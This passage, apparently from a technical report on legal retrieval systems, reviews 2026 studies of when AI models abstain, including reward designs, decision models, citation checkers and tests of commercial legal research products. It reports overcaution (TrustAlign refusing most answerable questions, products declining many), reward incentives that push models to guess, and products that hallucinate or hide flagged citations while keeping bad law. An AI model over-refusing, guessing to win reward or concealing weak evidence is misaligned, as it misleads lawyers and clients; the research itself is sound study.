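Training is the more ambitious approach, but there is a serious objection to using it in retrieval-based systems. A developer can find out which questions a model gets wrong and train it to reply "I don't know" to similar ones. The model then learns to decline based on what it learned in training, when it should decline based on whether the retrieved passages support an answer. It may decline a question about a client's lease because the lease wasn't in its training data, even though the lease is in the prompt. It may also answer "30 days" to the Veterans Affairs question because it learned the general rule well in training, even though the passages don't include the exception.

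Training can vary the passages so that whether the model should decline no longer depends only on what it already knows. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this with several retrievers. For each retriever, they randomly split the training questions into two halves. They ensure that the supporting passages are present for one half, and replace them with the same number of distracting passages for the other. Because the split differs between retrievers, the same question can appear both with and without its evidence.

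The model must either quote the sentences that support its answer or declare that the evidence is insufficient. It then gets a reward in stages:

1. It earns 0.5 for following the required format, and nothing at all otherwise.
2. It earns 1 more if it judged correctly whether the passages were sufficient. If it judged wrongly, scoring stops.
3. If the passages were sufficient and the model recognised this, it earns a further amount for how closely its quotation and answer match the reference.

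A model that declares the evidence insufficient may still offer an answer from memory, but that answer does not add to its score. So an honest declaration scores 1.5, while a lucky guess presented as supported by the evidence scores 0.5.

The rewards don't suit every firm. Let p be the chance that the passages are sufficient and c the expected reward for content. The expected reward is 0.5 + p(1 + c) for claiming the evidence is sufficient and 0.5 + (1 − p) for declaring it insufficient. Claiming sufficiency therefore has the higher expected reward when p exceeds 1/(2 + c), which is only a third if c is 1. The training algorithm rescales the rewards for each question, which probably offsets some of this bias towards answering. But a firm that wants to be 80% sure before it answers would probably want to raise the reward for correctly declaring the evidence insufficient.

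On questions about scientific papers, training raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B identified from 42.2% to 74.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, both figures rose, from 60.8% to 66.2% and from 89.5% to 91.6% respectively. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 27.4% to 88.9% but cut the share of unanswerable ones it identified from 89.2% to 44.6%. Its overall accuracy rose by 18 points, but a lawyer might prefer the untrained version's mistakes, since fewer of them involved unanswerable questions.

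Other training methods in the same comparison went to extremes. TrustAlign, applied to Qwen3-4B, refused 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but got only 11.5% of the answerable ones right. ARENA's reward made no provision for missing evidence, which again created an incentive to guess. A released 8B model trained with ARENA got 87.8% of the answerable questions right and never declined.

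Zhao and colleagues call the declaration abstention, but it is closer to a flag because an answer can follow it. It is a poor flag because it doesn't specify what is missing. A decision layer could discard the answer and use the declaration as a signal to search again or escalate. The larger of the two trained models has 8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

### Choosing between memory and passages

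SABER, the system in Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Trust or Abstain?*, leaves the language model as it is and trains two small predictors to read its internal state. One predicts whether the model's answer from memory is right, and the other whether its answer from the passages is right. It works as follows:

1. The system gives the model the question alone and records its internal state, as a sign of how much it knows about the subject.
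2. The model reasons its way to an answer three times from memory and three times from the passages.
3. The model reviews each line of reasoning, and the system records its internal state again and averages the three records for each source.
4. The predictors turn these records into two probabilities.
5. If only one probability passes the threshold, the system gives the answer from that source. If both pass, it gives the answer with the higher probability. If neither does, it abstains.

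Zhu and colleagues trained SABER's predictors on questions with known answers, from a collection of about 69,000 questions with passages. With the threshold at 0.5, SABER answered between 58.5% and 65.0% of questions, depending on the model, and got 12.9% to 17.2% of those wrong. Prompting did much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompting method answered 59.8% of questions and got 28.8% of those wrong, while SABER answered 65.0% and got 16.2% of those wrong. However, SABER had an advantage over the prompting methods because its predictors were trained on questions from the same sources as the test.

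A firm can also raise the threshold when the stakes are high, which an ordinary prompt doesn't allow.

SABER was trained on whether its answers were correct, so it will answer from memory when it rates the retrieved passages as unreliable. This is a problem for legal work, where the system should search again instead. SABER also needs access to the model's internal state, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

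The comparison included R-Tuning, a method that trains a model to admit uncertainty about its own knowledge. On questions where the answer from memory was wrong and the answer from the passages was right, the R-Tuned models got between 0% and 35.5% right, depending on the model and the question set. This result roughly fits the objection to training, but it is weak evidence because R-Tuning was designed for questions without passages.

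### Training models to score legal answers

None of these training experiments used legal text. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used it in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, but they trained reward models, which score answers written by other models. Developers use these scores to train a generator, and a system could also use them to choose between a draft answer and a refusal.

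Their benchmark, LegalRewardBench, starts from 100 questions that experts wrote about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, an Australian guide to directing juries. The guide is divided into 4,876 passages. Each question appears in six versions. Three contain the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contain ten distractors and no supporting passage. The researchers chose the distractors at random, by keyword search or by embedding search.

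Four language models then answered every version, which gave 2,400 answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each answer as an attempt or an abstention, and labeled whether each attempt was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. The researchers compared the four answers to each version in pairs. An abstention beat any attempt if the supporting passage was missing. If the passage was present, an attempt beat an abstention, and the researchers ranked two attempts by faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness. Of the 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and the researchers dropped the rest, which were ties.

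A reward model passes the test on a pair if it gives the winner the higher score. Guessing would pass on 50% of pairs. Ministral-8B passed on 59.3% before training, 61.9% after training on the legal pairs alone, and 67.6% after training on pairs from a general benchmark with no legal material.

Franzone and colleagues traced the weak result to the length of the answers. The training method scores an answer by adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to its words, so every extra word lowers the total. If every word had a probability of one half, a ten-word refusal would have a probability of about one in a thousand, and a hundred-word answer about one in 10^30. Refusals tend to be short and complete legal answers long, so a model can appear to favor declining only because refusals are shorter. The researchers rewrote refusals and losing answers to match the length and structure of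 good ones, while keeping their faults. After training on the rewritten pairs, Ministral-8B scored 81.8%, and adding the general pairs raised this to 84.9%, a gain of 25.6 points. Gemma 2 2B rose from 61.8% to 81.4%.

The gains are large for a change that added no legal content. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to recognise the style of the rewritten refusals, which also seem to appear in the evaluation.

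The missing-passage versions are also easier than many real gaps. When the researchers removed a supporting passage, they also excluded every other passage from the same topic section of the guide. This prevents another passage from supplying the answer by accident, but it also means the versions never test whether a model can detect a missing exception when the general rule is present, as in the Veterans Affairs question.

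The researchers then tested the trained model on American law. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B rose 16.2 points, from 54.2% to 70.4%. The gain is less impressive because the model had answered "yes" to almost every question before training, getting 100% of the "yes" questions right and 0.3% of the "no" questions. Afterwards it got 60.7% and 74.2%. Losing the bias towards "yes" is real progress, but the test measures whether a model picks the right conclusion from a statute, not whether it would decline to answer. Two Qwen models gained only 2.6 and 2.2 points on the same questions. On bar exam questions, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points, well within the margin of error.

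LegalRewardBench tests models that score pairs of finished answers. Nobody has yet shown that a generator trained with these scores declines more reliably, let alone that a deployed legal product would. Language models assigned all the labels. When three other models repeated the labeling, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed, but agreement among models doesn't replace a check by lawyers.

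### Whether better models will remove the problem

Results published in June 2025 cast doubt on many developers' expectation that separate safeguards will become unnecessary as models improve. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many with false premises or missing details, and reported that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation based on their own tests of search models. If training rewards only the final answer, a model that misjudges its evidence but still answers correctly learns to repeat the misjudgment.

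Qwen3-235B was an exception to this pattern in the tests by Itai and colleagues. Its reasoning version did slightly better than the ordinary version on questions it should decline, scoring 90.0% against 86.7% in Japanese and 91.7% against 90.0% in English. It also declined somewhat more often when the evidence was available.

There is little evidence on the models of 2026. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, without giving them any documents. In Şenol's self-questioning method, a model lists the facts it needs to answer, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if its average confidence reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9% on average, and the models answered 87.6% of the questions.

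On average, 68.7% of the declined questions were ones the same model had answered correctly when it had to choose an option. The models had been wrong on the other 31.3%, compared with 13.1% of all questions, so the method did pick out riskier ones. With penalties of 20 and 4, declining these questions was right because their 31.3% error rate is above the 20% threshold. If declined questions go to a reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time, the threshold is 35%, and answering them would have been slightly better.

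The models' confidence scores also gave little control over how often they answered. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the answer rate only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because most scores were near the top of the range. A firm that chose 0.8 to be strict would have declined few more questions than at 0.5. The method also takes three model calls per question.

For GPT-5.5, self-questioning reduced wrong answers from 11.0% to 8.7% of all questions and right answers from 89.0% to about 83.2%. Claude 5 Sonnet's results were almost the same. With a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer and 4 for declining, GPT-5.5's total penalty falls from 220 to about 206 per 100 questions, so even a strong model gained a little from an explicit step before answering. I would not conclude much more from this test. The much smaller and older Mistral 7B scored 89.1% without the method, and eight of the eleven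 models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, so the test can't show whether better models are better at declining.

Tests that deduct points for wrong answers are better suited to the question. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, all four frontier models scored below zero once the penalty for an error reached three points, though newer models have since replaced them. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, also deducts points for errors but not for abstentions. Both tests ask for facts from memory, so even an excellent score wouldn't show that a model notices when information is missing from a set of documents.

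Better models will probably take over some of the work of deciding when to abstain. Small models can already recognise that five passages contain nothing about the question when given a clear instruction and a decision field. Stronger models should also be better at reading split tables and inferring unstated figures, which would reduce false abstentions. They might remember that a statute was superseded by an amendment passed before their training ended, but they would still need the date and status fields of a coverage report to learn of a later amendment.

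## Experiments on a second model that checks legal and medical answers

A system can use a second model to notice wrong or missing answers instead of relying on its generator. The second model looks at the same question and sources, and the decision layer compares the two results before anything reaches the user. The closest test of this in law is *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), in which models had to pick the authority a court had cited from options that sometimes didn't include it. Four of the ten models were decision models, a new and very cheap kind.

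### How decision models work

A decision model receives a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Developers build decision models on top of language models, but decision models write no text, so they can't explain their choices. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and called it a System One model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe trains Jev by rewarding probabilities that match outcomes, but keeps the details secret.

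The format suits checking legal authority because the question has a closed set of answers. The court cited either one of the listed holdings (the legal points that cases decided) or none of them. The probabilities also let a firm choose its own threshold for declining to answer.

Many decision models return a further number called "confidence", which is not the chance of being right. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives Jev's formula:

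c = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p is the highest probability and K is the number of options. The score is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that four small open models instead return one minus the normalized entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread.

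Suppose a model gives one of six options 60% and each of the others 8%. Jev's formula gives a confidence of 0.52, and the entropy formula gives 0.27. A firm that set its threshold on the confidence field could therefore change how often its system declines just by switching suppliers. The firm should set the threshold on the probability instead. Even then, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out, calibration describes groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee any single answer.

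### A legal test with the right answer removed

American judges often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses that states what the cited case held. Each question in CaseHOLD, a dataset of court opinions, omits this note and lists five holdings as possible replacements. One is the court's own, and the other four come from other citations with similar wording.

Demir ran all 5,314 test items in this form, and then again with a sixth option stating that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 items in the second version, a similarly worded holding from another item replaced the correct one, so "none" became the right answer. In one of these items, the passage cites *In re Bernal* to support a court's refusal to create a remedy in hindsight. All six generators selected the substitute, which concerns claims and remedies pursued too late, while three of the four decision models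 selected "none".

A wrong pick is a holding chosen when none of those offered is correct. The table gives wrong picks as a share of the 1,670 items without a correct holding, and false abstentions as a share of the other 3,644.

| Model | Accuracy, original task | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
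| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
| *Generators* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
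| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

Accuracy on the original task did not reliably predict caution. Perplexity's pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy on that task at about 1/55 of the cost, but it chose a wrong answer on more than half of the items that had no right answer.

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but that count makes it look better than it is, because Jev also chose the wrong holding fairly often when the right one was present. Combining the published rates gives wrong citations on about 18.1% of all items for Jev and about 18.7% for Gemini. Jev also abstained unnecessarily on 18.0% of all items, compared with 2.9% for Gemini. For a firm that used each model's answers as given and ignored the models' prices, Jev would be the better choice only if a wrong citation did more than 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary abstention.

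Rather than take a decision model's own answer, a firm can decline whenever the model's probability of "none" passes a threshold the firm has chosen. The chance that an item without a correct holding received a higher probability of "none" than an item with one ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, depending on the model. When Demir set the threshold to match each generator's false-abstention rate, pplx-decider and d1-ultra detected more of the missing holdings than every generator except Gemini. At Gemini's rate of 4.2%, pplx-decider detected 57.7% of them and Gemini 62.2%. Decision models therefore seem to be better value than cheap generators, but they don't replace a good one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on contract questions, where Jev was the cheapest and fastest model but hosted language models were more accurate.

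A generator can also state its confidence if asked. In a pilot on 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding on 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Having it decline to answer when its confidence was below 90% still cut its wrong picks to about the same level as a decision model's veto did. Finding such a cut-off requires labelled questions.

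All six generators were inexpensive models running at low reasoning settings, so these results don't show how a flagship model would do at a higher setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash may also be an unusually cautious generator. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), researchers removed the correct answer from questions in six tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered between 17% and 54% of these questions, the lowest rate of any model on each test, while the Qwen models answered at least 90%.

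Some of the models' caution may also come from memory. Given only the citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time and pplx-decider 71.2%, compared with 20% by chance. A model that has memorized a case's holding can easily detect that none of the options matches. Replacing the real names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' scores by at most 5.7 points, but that check covered only the original task, in which the right holding was always among the options. A model would have no such memory of a client's private documents to help it detect that an answer is missing.

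### Combining two models

Demir tested three ways of pairing a decision model with a generator:

- In a *veto*, the system accepts the generator's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" exceeds a threshold.
- In an *agreement gate*, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends everything else to a person.
- In the cheapest arrangement, the decision model answers first if its top probability is high enough, and the system calls the generator only for the remaining questions.

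With the veto, the decision model can block an answer only when it classifies the holding as missing. The gate also blocks an answer when the two models select different holdings, and it has no threshold to set. The third arrangement mainly saves money rather than catching errors, because the decision model's confident mistakes never reach the generator.

Demir tuned the thresholds on 30% of the items and reported on the other 3,720. On those items, a gate that paired Gemini with pplx-decider gave these results:

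| | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4% | 12.7% | 78.0% |

The gate roughly halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to the cost of running the models. GLM 5.3 Flash with the same gate had a wrong-citation rate of 12.8%, well below Gemini's rate without the gate, and cost about one-ninth as much. A firm on a small budget might therefore do better with two cheap models than with one expensive one.

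An agreement gate works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Demir had some reason to expect that they would from an earlier benchmark, *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), in which seven models judged 3,396 claims about New York cases. Of these claims, 8.5% were misjudged by at least three models, but only eight claims were misjudged by all seven.

The two models' mistakes still overlap a good deal. Pplx-decider cited a wrong holding on about 26% of all items. If its errors were unrelated to Gemini's, both models would be wrong on fewer than 5% of items, and some of those wrong answers would differ. The gate let through wrong answers on 9.4% of items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison of models that grade text, also has the phrase "Wrong in the Same Places" in its subtitle. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker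 evidence than their separate error rates suggest, so a firm should measure the error rate among agreed answers directly.

### When the gate pays for its extra reviews

Let a wrong citation cost k times as much as an unnecessary review. Per 100 items, Gemini alone then costs 18.4k + 3.0, and the gate costs 9.4k + 12.7. The two are equal when

k = (12.7 − 3.0) / (18.4 − 9.4) = 9.7 / 9.0 ≈ 1.1.

The gate is therefore worth using once the penalty for a wrong citation is slightly higher than the penalty for an unnecessary review. With the earlier penalties of 20 for an error and 4 for declining, k is 5. If an unnecessary review counts as 1, the gate then lowers the total penalty per 100 items from 95 to about 60.

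But unnecessary reviews are only part of the reviewer's work. When the system correctly reports that no holding fits, Demir counts the result as correct, even though someone still has to find the right authority. The published rates imply that Gemini alone would refer about 23% of all items to a person. With the gate, it would refer between 35% and 41%, depending on how many of the remaining wrong citations fall on items without a correct holding. If every referral costs the same, the break-even rises to between 1.4 and 2.1. That is still low for a document that will go to a court, but a firm that planned its staffing around 12.7% would have about a third of the people it needs.

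Nobody seems to have measured k for legal research. Demir tried values of 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. At k = 1, d1-ultra alone was nearly as good as any combination. At k = 5, some combination was best for every pair of models. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to review and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. A firm that considers a wrong citation ten times worse than a needless lookup should expect the system to answer fewer than half of its questions without review, if those questions are as hard as these and gaps are as common.

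The break-even also depends on how the test was built. Nearly a third of the items had no right answer, which may be far more than in practice, and rarer gaps would change the number of referrals. The models also received five ready-made options, while a retrieval-based system would first have to find the cases and extract their holdings. A missing holding is only one kind of gap. If a later court has overruled the cited case, both models may correctly agree on what the case held, and the gate will pass the answer unless the coverage report's status field shows that the case was overruled.

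### A checker on the firm's own computers

Many firms can't send client material to an outside service, which rules out Jev and most other commercial models for that work. Demir therefore tested whether an open model could learn to copy Jev, using Qwen3-8B, which can run on a single workstation. Demir trained one copy for about 90 minutes to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items, without giving it any correct answers, and trained another copy on the correct answers instead.

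| Model | Accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that are right. The copy performs almost the same as Jev and is slightly better calibrated. The untrained model has the lowest wrong-pick rate, but only because it answers "none" to most questions. A vendor could therefore make a useless product look excellent by advertising only its wrong-pick rate.

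When correct answers are available, training on them works better than copying a decision model. By the same calculation as for Jev and Gemini, the version trained on correct answers cites a wrong holding on about 20% of all items and abstains unnecessarily on 5%, compared with 19% and 17% for the copy of Jev. Demir trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little. Copying a decision model makes more sense for questions that nobody has labelled. A firm could collect the decision model's probabilities on published opinions, train a copy on them, and run the copy on private files, but it should first test the copy on its own questions because the copy also learns the decision model's mistakes.

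### The same test in medicine

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, compared 23 models, including two versions of Jev and ten similar models, on 15 medical datasets. In one experiment, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions about diagnosis, treatment and similar judgements.

| Model | Correct, original question | Correct, right answer replaced |
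|---|---|---|
| D3-27B (decision model) | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (generator) | 82.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (generator) | 78.9% | 69.0% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Jev chose a wrong option on about 34% of the altered questions, close to its 30% on CaseHOLD, but in medicine it had no advantage over the generators. Even on questions that Jev 1.14 had originally answered correctly, Du and colleagues found that it detected that the answer was missing only 71.0% of the time.

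This experiment can't measure false abstention, because "none of the above" was the right choice on every altered question. A model that always chose it would get a perfect score. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) could measure it, because only 18 of its 70 cases left out the correct diagnosis. A small open model called Laya chose "none of the above" in 9 of those 18, compared with 3 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 4 for GPT-6 Luna. But Laya also chose it in 32 of the 52 cases that listed the correct diagnosis, compared with 2 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and none for GPT-6 Luna. Eighteen cases are too few to rank the models, but none of the three reliably noticed a missing diagnosis.

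Du and colleagues also added an option to abstain to the original answer options. Jev chose it on about 4.5% of questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was at most 0.5 points higher than its original accuracy on the full set, and that gain came from leaving out harder questions. On the questions it still answered, Jev did slightly worse than it had without the option.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports a similar result for an option to hand the question to a stronger model. On real tasks, Jev chose this option for only 3 of its 40 errors. For every model tested except one, referring the same share of questions with a threshold on the model's top probability instead made the remaining answers more accurate.

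These results seem to conflict with Jev's heavy use of "none" on CaseHOLD. The difference may arise because "None of these holdings is right" is a statement about the documents, while "I can't answer reliably" is about the model. If that explanation is correct, a decision layer should check whether any of the authorities fits, and use the probabilities to decide when to escalate.

### High confidence without evidence

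A confidence threshold only helps if confidence falls when the evidence is poor. Demir cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, *Beyond Answer Confidence* (2026), which found that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. A decision model therefore can't replace an evidence check, because its confidence may reflect what the model already knows, or just which option sounds most plausible.

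Out-of-date evidence causes a related problem. In one part of *What Can't Jev Decide?*, models answered questions about a log of events, sometimes with a summary that was no longer accurate. Models were usually less confident when they made errors of their own. For Jev, confidence as a signal of these errors scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. When the stale summary caused the error, the score fell to between 0.18 and 0.66. It was below chance for 7 of the 11 models, which means those models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A superseded statute is likely to have the same effect.

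The error rate at a given probability also depends on the material. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev 1.13 gave 877 answers a probability of at least 90%, and only 1.7% of these were wrong. Across the 15 datasets that Du and colleagues used, about 20% of Jev's answers above the same threshold were wrong. It assigned a probability of 100% to 1,819 decisions in those datasets, and 102 of them were wrong. Error rates also differ between models. On the multiple-choice questions, the error rate above 90% was 2.7% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 10.8% for Solar Decide. A threshold that a vendor recommends for one kind of question therefore needs a fresh test before it is used with another model or practice area.

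Asking about each option separately can improve a model's probabilities. Du and colleagues asked each model a yes-or-no question about every option, such as "Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?", and then scaled the "yes" probabilities to add up to 100%. If appendicitis gets 84% and three other diagnoses get 2% each, the scaled probability of appendicitis is 84/90, or about 93%. Among answers above a 90% threshold, this raised Jev's accuracy from about 80% to between 90% and 97%. Much of the gain came from answering less often, since the answer rate fell from around 41% to between 19% and 25%. Among each method's most confident 5% of answers, the separate questions still did better, with 99% correct against 94–95%, but among the most confident 25% the gap was at most about two points. For D3-27B, the same change made the selection of answers worse.

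The scaling also hides cases where every option gets a low "yes" probability, which may mean the right answer is missing. It can make the best of these poor candidates look strong. A decision layer could check the unscaled probabilities first and escalate if all of them are low, but this needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

### Checking citations in a finished draft

With the same approach, a model can check a whole draft or court filing by testing each citation against its source. This is harder than picking from a list, because the model has to find the source and then decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

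Demir and Canbaz tested how well seven models could check claims against a court opinion when given its full text. A language model had written the claims. The opinion supported some, contradicted others, and didn't address the rest. The models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the unaddressed ones. The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claims that introduced a precedent the opinion never mentions were the hardest to catch.

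The models made some of these errors because they relied on outside knowledge. One opinion refers only to a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), and the claim describes this as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The models often accepted the claim because the description is legally accurate, even though it doesn't appear in the opinion. Many lawyers would accept it too, so the benchmark is strict.

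Liu and colleagues tested checkers on the full task of checking legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed before 2022, put errors into half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models. The inserted errors were nonexistent cases, citations that belong to a different case, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

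| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Searching helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but about three in five of its flags were still false alarms. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because many cases' page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A firm could reasonably prefer GPT-5 for a brief due in the Supreme Court and Claude Code for routine work. In real briefs with fewer errors, a larger share of both checkers' flags would be false.

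Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the database, because the checker treated a missing document as proof that the case didn't exist. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 from other sources and left 33 unresolved. A citation checker therefore needs at least three results: confirmed, contradicted, and not in the collections searched. Citations in the last group should go to someone with access to a fuller database. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so even a confirmed citation may be unusable.

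Searching is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, often repeating searches that had already failed. Among the errors Liu and colleagues examined, 36.7% of the misses happened because the checker reached its 30-step limit before verifying the citation. A firm might save much of this effort by using a search agent only to find each opinion, then a decision model to judge whether the opinion supports the claim. None of these experiments tested that combination.

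## Tests of legal research products and the record of court cases

A firm that buys a legal research product usually can't see its retriever, its prompts or its threshold for declining to answer, so it can only ask the product questions and grade the answers. Magesh and colleagues tested products from the two dominant American vendors this way. They questioned Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI in the spring of 2024 and published the results in a law journal in 2025. Lexis+ AI's responses were changing even during the study, so the error rates are now out of date. The study is still useful because it reports how often each product failed to answer as well as how often it was wrong.

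### The Stanford test of 2024 products

The test had 202 questions. The researchers wrote or adapted 162 and copied the other 40 from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course. They publicly registered the full list before running the test, so they couldn't pick the questions on which the products did badly. Eighty questions were general legal research, and 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

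Three people graded all the answers by hand. A fourth, who had not discussed the work with them, regraded 48 answers and agreed with their grades 85.4% of the time.

In the table, hallucinated answers contain a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. Incomplete answers are refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers that cite no authority. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

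| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 45–50% |

Earlier that year, a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw product "to nearly zero". The test refutes that claim, but it doesn't show how often the product failed in ordinary use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They warn against reading their figures as a general error rate. Westlaw's product also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so its answers had more chances to include a false statement.

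### Products that declined more did not err less

Ask Practical Law AI left by far the most questions without a complete answer, yet nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Lexis+ AI left the fewest such questions and had the most reliable answers. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's product and Ask Practical Law AI also responded to fewer questions than GPT-4, which had no documents to search, but that their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

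Declining the riskiest questions should make the remaining answers more reliable, but Ask Practical Law AI was still unreliable. However, the comparison is between different products, and Ask Practical Law AI might have done even worse if it had answered every question.

Ask Practical Law AI's limited collection probably explains most of its gaps. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two products search cases, statutes and regulations. Many of the questions were therefore outside its collection, and it was right to decline them. The decision was harder when an article touched on the subject without settling the question. For a bar exam question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a plane crash, the product retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was really about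 negligence.

On the false-premise questions, Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated because it refused to answer most of them. Lexis+ AI often corrected the premise, which also avoids a false statement but is more useful because the lawyer learns what the law is. For example, when asked about a six-year time limit for certain retaliation claims under the False Claims Act, it explained that the premise was mistaken and cited the amended statute.

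When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. Its embedding search presumably returned the nearest match to "Luther". A search for the name in a list of judges would have found nothing, and the system could have reported that.

In numerous answers, Westlaw's product stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first, added citations afterwards, and withheld any that Westlaw's citator had marked with a red flag. If so, the check removed the citation that could have alerted the reader but left the bad law in the answer. A decision layer should use the citator's result before the generator writes, and withhold the proposition along with the citation.

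With the earlier penalties of 20 points for an error and 4 for declining, Lexis+ AI would incur about 412 points per 100 questions, Ask Practical Law AI about 590 to 630, and Westlaw's product about 760. A system that declined every question would incur 400, so at those penalties, on questions this hard, a firm would have done slightly better with no answers than with the best of the three products. The calculation treats every hallucinated answer as equally harmful and every incomplete one as a refusal, which is too harsh on some answers of each kind. A firm should also test with its own mix of questions, because Lexis+ AI would incur far fewer points than constant refusal if the error rate among its answers fell from 21% to 10%.

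### The Vals test and its lawyer baseline

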